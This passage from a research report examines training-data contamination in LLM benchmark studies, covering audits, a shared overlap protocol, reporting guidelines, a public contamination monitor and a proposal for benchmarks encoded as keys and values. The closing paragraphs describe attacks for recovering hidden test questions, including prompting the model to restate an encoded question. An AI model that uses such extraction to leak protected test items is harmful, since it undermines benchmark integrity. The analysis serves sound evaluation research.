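Reviewers could narrow the range without testing any models if papers reported the exact model version, the source of the test items and when those items first went online. They could then rule out papers whose tests the model could not have seen. If this ruled out 20 of the 70 unscreened papers in every 100, the highest possible share of affected papers would fall from 70% to 50%.

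An audit of a random sample would be the most useful evidence on the remaining papers. Auditors could search the training data where it is public and, where it is not, repeat the tests with newly written items of the same difficulty. If they audited 100 randomly chosen papers from the original 70% and found ten affected, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected in that group would be about 6% to 17%. Across all papers in the field, it would be about 4% to 12%, much narrower than 0 to 70%.

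That calculation assumes the audit finds every affected paper. If it found only half of them, the range would double to about 8% to 24%. The sample also has to be random, because papers that someone already suspects are likely to have more overlap than the rest.

An audit should also measure how much each score changes, since many affected papers may still have reached the right conclusion. Suppose overlap adds three points to a model's score. If a paper reports that the model passed an exam with 62% when the pass mark is 60%, its conclusion is wrong. If another paper reports that a new prompting method raised the model's score by 15 points, its conclusion still holds if overlap added the same three points to the scores with and without the method.

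## Why do most papers not check, and what could change that?

Some researchers could not search a model's training data, while others could have but did not. Even those without access could have used newer test items or mentioned the risk. The people who surveyed these papers recorded what the papers contain and did not ask the authors why they had not checked, so explanations are mostly guesswork.

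### Who could have checked

Closed training data is the best-supported explanation for why most researchers don't search for overlap. Most of the ICSE papers used at least one commercial model, and even open models often come without their training data.

Closed data is unlikely to explain why authors fail to mention overlap. They can acknowledge the risk without seeing the training data, yet two thirds of the ICSE papers did not discuss it as a threat. Acknowledgement also became more common as researchers moved to closed models.

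Developers always have their own training data, so lack of access can't explain why most of them report so little about overlap.

### Cost, weak demand and the penalty for openness

Cost is a plausible obstacle to checking for researchers who test open-data models. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of earlier search systems, the indexes took up between two and 29 times as much space as the text. The original infini-gram's index took up six times as much, so it would have needed about 270 terabytes for their 46 terabytes of text. Searching for paraphrases is harder still, and even Spiesberger and colleagues, who were studying overlap, searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. But nobody appears to have measured how often cost stops researchers from checking.

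The computation a check requires is a weaker excuse for developers. Zhang and colleagues' program loads the n-grams of the test items into memory and reads through the training data once, without an index. That data can run to terabytes, but training a model on it takes far more computation than reading through it once.

Three developers published adequate information after Zhang and colleagues contacted them, which is some evidence that asking helps. But 21 others did not publish it, so asking is usually not enough.

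We can only guess whether reviewers ask about overlap. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* warns that publication and reviewing norms "can pressure authors to downplay weaknesses", and that page limits leave little room to discuss them, but it gives no data on either point. It also mentions a survey of 105 members of conference programme committees, but that survey was about how authors should report prompts. Even people who are concerned about a problem may not check for it. In the small survey of people who work with language models in finance, far more called look-ahead bias critical than said they regularly ran technical checks for bias.

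Publishing training data makes a developer's mistakes easier to find. Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data only because Ai2 had released it. The same problem in a competitor's closed data would probably have gone unnoticed. There is no direct evidence, however, that developers keep their data closed to avoid such discoveries. They may be more worried about copyright claims or about helping competitors.

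### The shared protocol that stalled

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to measure overlap in the same way, so that readers could compare the results. Their protocol let a developer keep its training data private:

1. The researchers published the test items, which came from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, together with the programs for measuring overlap.
2. The developer ran the first program on its training data. For each test item, this calculated how much of the question and how much of the reference answer appeared in the data, using runs of 13 tokens.
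3. The developer sent back the figures for individual items, and the researchers combined them into published statistics for each test.

In the statistics, an item counted as a possible overlap if its question or answer shared at least one 13-token run with the training data. It counted as a likely overlap if at least 80% of the tokens in both the question and the answer fell within shared runs. This would separate most stock phrases from copied items. However, a reference answer that is a single number is too short to match, so even an exact copy of the problem would count only as a possible overlap.

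Almost all the developers involved would share figures for individual items if these did not identify the items or reveal the matching text. One was willing to share the matching n-grams, which let the researchers calculate new measures without going back to the developer. Another ran an early version that recorded only whether each item had a match, and the researchers never got it to run a later version. Each revision of the method meant asking a company to search terabytes of data again.

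Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the protocol did not spread. Cohere had still published no analysis when the count ended. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of incentives for transparency.

The explanation is credible, though it comes only from the researchers, not the companies that declined. A developer that took part would have spent staff time to publish a number that might embarrass it, while competitors published nothing. Requiring every developer to take part would remove that disadvantage, but readers would still have to trust each developer to run the program on all its training data.

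### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should contain, and three recent ones deal with overlap in different ways. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items for medical research. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) has 44 items, which a panel of 54 experts agreed on. The third, a set of guidelines for software engineering by 22 researchers, first appeared in August 2025 and was last revised in June 2026.

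| Guideline | Words that bear on overlap | What authors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Report the "last date of training" and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data | None of the three responses, but readers can compare the dates |
| REFINE | "assessing the risk of contamination" | Acknowledge overlap and judge how likely it is |
| Software engineering guidelines, all studies | "must discuss potential data leakage effects and their impact on results" | Acknowledge |
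| Software engineering guidelines, new benchmarks | "should adopt concrete contamination-prevention mechanisms" | Avoid and screen, as a recommendation |

No item in TRIPOD-LLM's main checklist mentions overlap by name, though Gallifant and colleagues explain in their discussion that reporting the dates helps readers judge the potential for leakage. The separate checklist for abstracts comes closer, since it includes whether the test data "was held out during training/tuning where relevant". But authors who test someone else's model are allowed to state that the developer has not provided the information, so a study of a closed model can comply without telling readers anything about overlap. Reporting in radiology did not improve in the first months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, though that was probably too soon to see an effect.

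REFINE is more direct, but its discussion defines contamination as overlap with the pretraining data. Read literally, that definition leaves out later stages of training, where the ZebraLogic puzzles were. REFINE's online form could make future surveys easier, because authors answer "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and can export their answers as a spreadsheet. If journals published those answers, researchers could count them without coding every paper by hand, although they would still need to check a sample.

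The software engineering guidelines are strictest for people who design benchmarks, recommending that they keep some items private, add canary strings, and investigate whether the source material is already in common training corpora. Researchers who use an existing benchmark only have to discuss the risk of overlap. The guidelines also warn against listing threats without explaining how each one applies to the study, and advise reviewers that a formulaic limitations section may justify a major revision.

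If every author followed these rules, the rate of acknowledgement in software engineering would approach 100%, but the rate of screening might not change. The recommendation most likely to increase screening, in another part of the guidelines, is that researchers who test commercial models also include an open model for comparison, preferably one with documented training data, so that they can check the data for benchmark items. Many more studies would then include at least one model that researchers could screen, although finding no overlap for that model would not rule it out for the commercial ones.

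Authors have to follow guidelines only when a journal, conference or funder enforces them. Gallifant and colleagues urge editors to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during submission and peer review, and funders to require a reporting plan. REFINE proposes that journals add the checklist to their instructions for authors.

Some publishers and conferences already have compulsory rules on related matters. According to the software engineering guidelines, the 2026 authorship policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computing research, requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself. The guidelines also describe a reproducibility checklist for each paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which covers topics such as algorithms, experimental setup and statistics. A question about overlap would fit easily into such a checklist. To encourage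 actual checks, the question would have to cover what the authors did and found, not only whether they had discussed the risk.

### Searching public web data

Public search tools can make some checks practical for an ordinary research team. Xu and colleagues built infini-gram mini with an FM-index, a data structure that compresses text while keeping it searchable. To save space, it stores only some of the positions where strings occur and recalculates the others during a search. The index is 44% of the size of the text, or about 20 terabytes for their 46 terabytes. Building it took 50 days on one large machine and would have taken 19 hours on 75 such machines.

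Other researchers can search the finished index through a website or a programming interface. They can also use Infini-gram mini's Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System, a public page that shows how much of each benchmark appears in eight collections of text: The Pile, DCLM-baseline and six monthly crawls of the web from January to June 2025.

To submit a benchmark, a researcher uploads a file of test items or links to a public dataset on Hugging Face. They also specify which part of each item to check, normally the question or, for reading tests, the passage. The benchmark then joins a queue, and the results appear in a section for community submissions.

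The system takes a 50-character string from the start of each word in the item and looks it up:

match score = strings found at least once / all strings checked

An item counts as "dirty" if its score is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and "clean" if it is below 20%. The page reports the percentage of dirty items, and the table gives this figure for five of the 24 benchmarks in the original study.

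| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Jan 2025 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SQuAD | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The share of checked GSM8K items found in the monthly crawl rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June. A few pages that contain most of the test could cause this jump if the crawler visited them only in May. Developers often combine many crawls, so the highest monthly figure is more informative than the latest. A developer who used all six crawls without removing any matches would have at least 74.2% of the checked GSM8K items in its data.

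For a closed model, these figures are indirect evidence. The developer may have filtered out those pages, or added copies from other sources during post-training. The search also misses paraphrases, so the zeros for LiveCodeBench don't rule out rewritten problems. But an author who tests a commercial model could still report what share of the test was on the public web before the model's training cutoff, which is much more useful than saying that overlap is possible. In August 2026 the system's newest crawl was still from June 2025, so the system could not check more recent tests.

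### Tests that resist overlap

Another approach is to protect each test once, instead of asking researchers to check for overlap in every paper that uses it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes publishing test questions in a form that a model can answer but can't easily learn from. Its main argument is that private tests, new tests and searches for overlap all have lasting drawbacks.

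The proposal relies on a difference between training a language model and using it. When a model reads a question, it calculates numbers called keys and values for every token at each of its layers. It can then write an answer from these stored numbers without the words. Ordinary training needs the words, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The benchmark's designers would therefore publish the keys and values, plus one more set of numbers for the last token, and keep the questions secret. They would publish the answers as normal text, since an answer is of little use to a model without its question.

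Keys and values from one model don't work in another, so the designers would encode the questions with a widely adopted "anchor" model, and anyone testing a different model would have to translate them. The paper suggests calculating the translation from the two models' parameters. In the longer term, it suggests describing each question by its similarity to a shared set of 100 to 500 sample texts, which would not favour any one model.

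The costs are considerable:

- **Storage.** A test with 100,000 tokens of questions would take up about 50 gigabytes when encoded with Llama 2 7B, compared with less than a megabyte as text. The paper gives a figure of 350 megabytes with compression, but that means keeping only 0.7% of the stored numbers.
- **Errors in the test.** Researchers could not read the questions, so they would find it harder to spot faulty ones. The software engineering guidelines note that even HumanEval, a short and widely used test, had bugs when it was released.
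- **Errors in translation.** Translation works best between models with similar designs. A model could therefore score lower because it differs from the anchor model, which would distort comparisons in a new way.
- **Limited scope.** The method suits single questions with fixed answers. It does not suit conversations, or tests in which a model takes actions and responds to the results.

Access is also a problem, because commercial models normally accept text, not keys and values. Outside researchers could not run such a test on them unless the developer provided a special interface. The proposal would therefore be least useful to researchers who test closed models, and they can't search the training data either.

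The strongest objection is that someone could recover the questions. The paper cites attacks that reconstruct text from keys and values, even after compression. These attacks work well on models that use multi-head attention, an older design, but much less well on many newer models. To make recovery harder, the paper suggests adding noise, disguising the numbers or withholding the anchor model's parameters.

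A simpler attack might get around some of these defences. The encoded questions are supposed to make a model behave as if it had read the original text, and a model that has read a question can usually repeat it. Anyone who can run the test could therefore add an instruction to write out the question. Heavy compression might prevent an exact copy, but a good paraphrase could be enough to contaminate later training data. The designers would need to show that a model can understand and answer an encoded question without being able to restate it.
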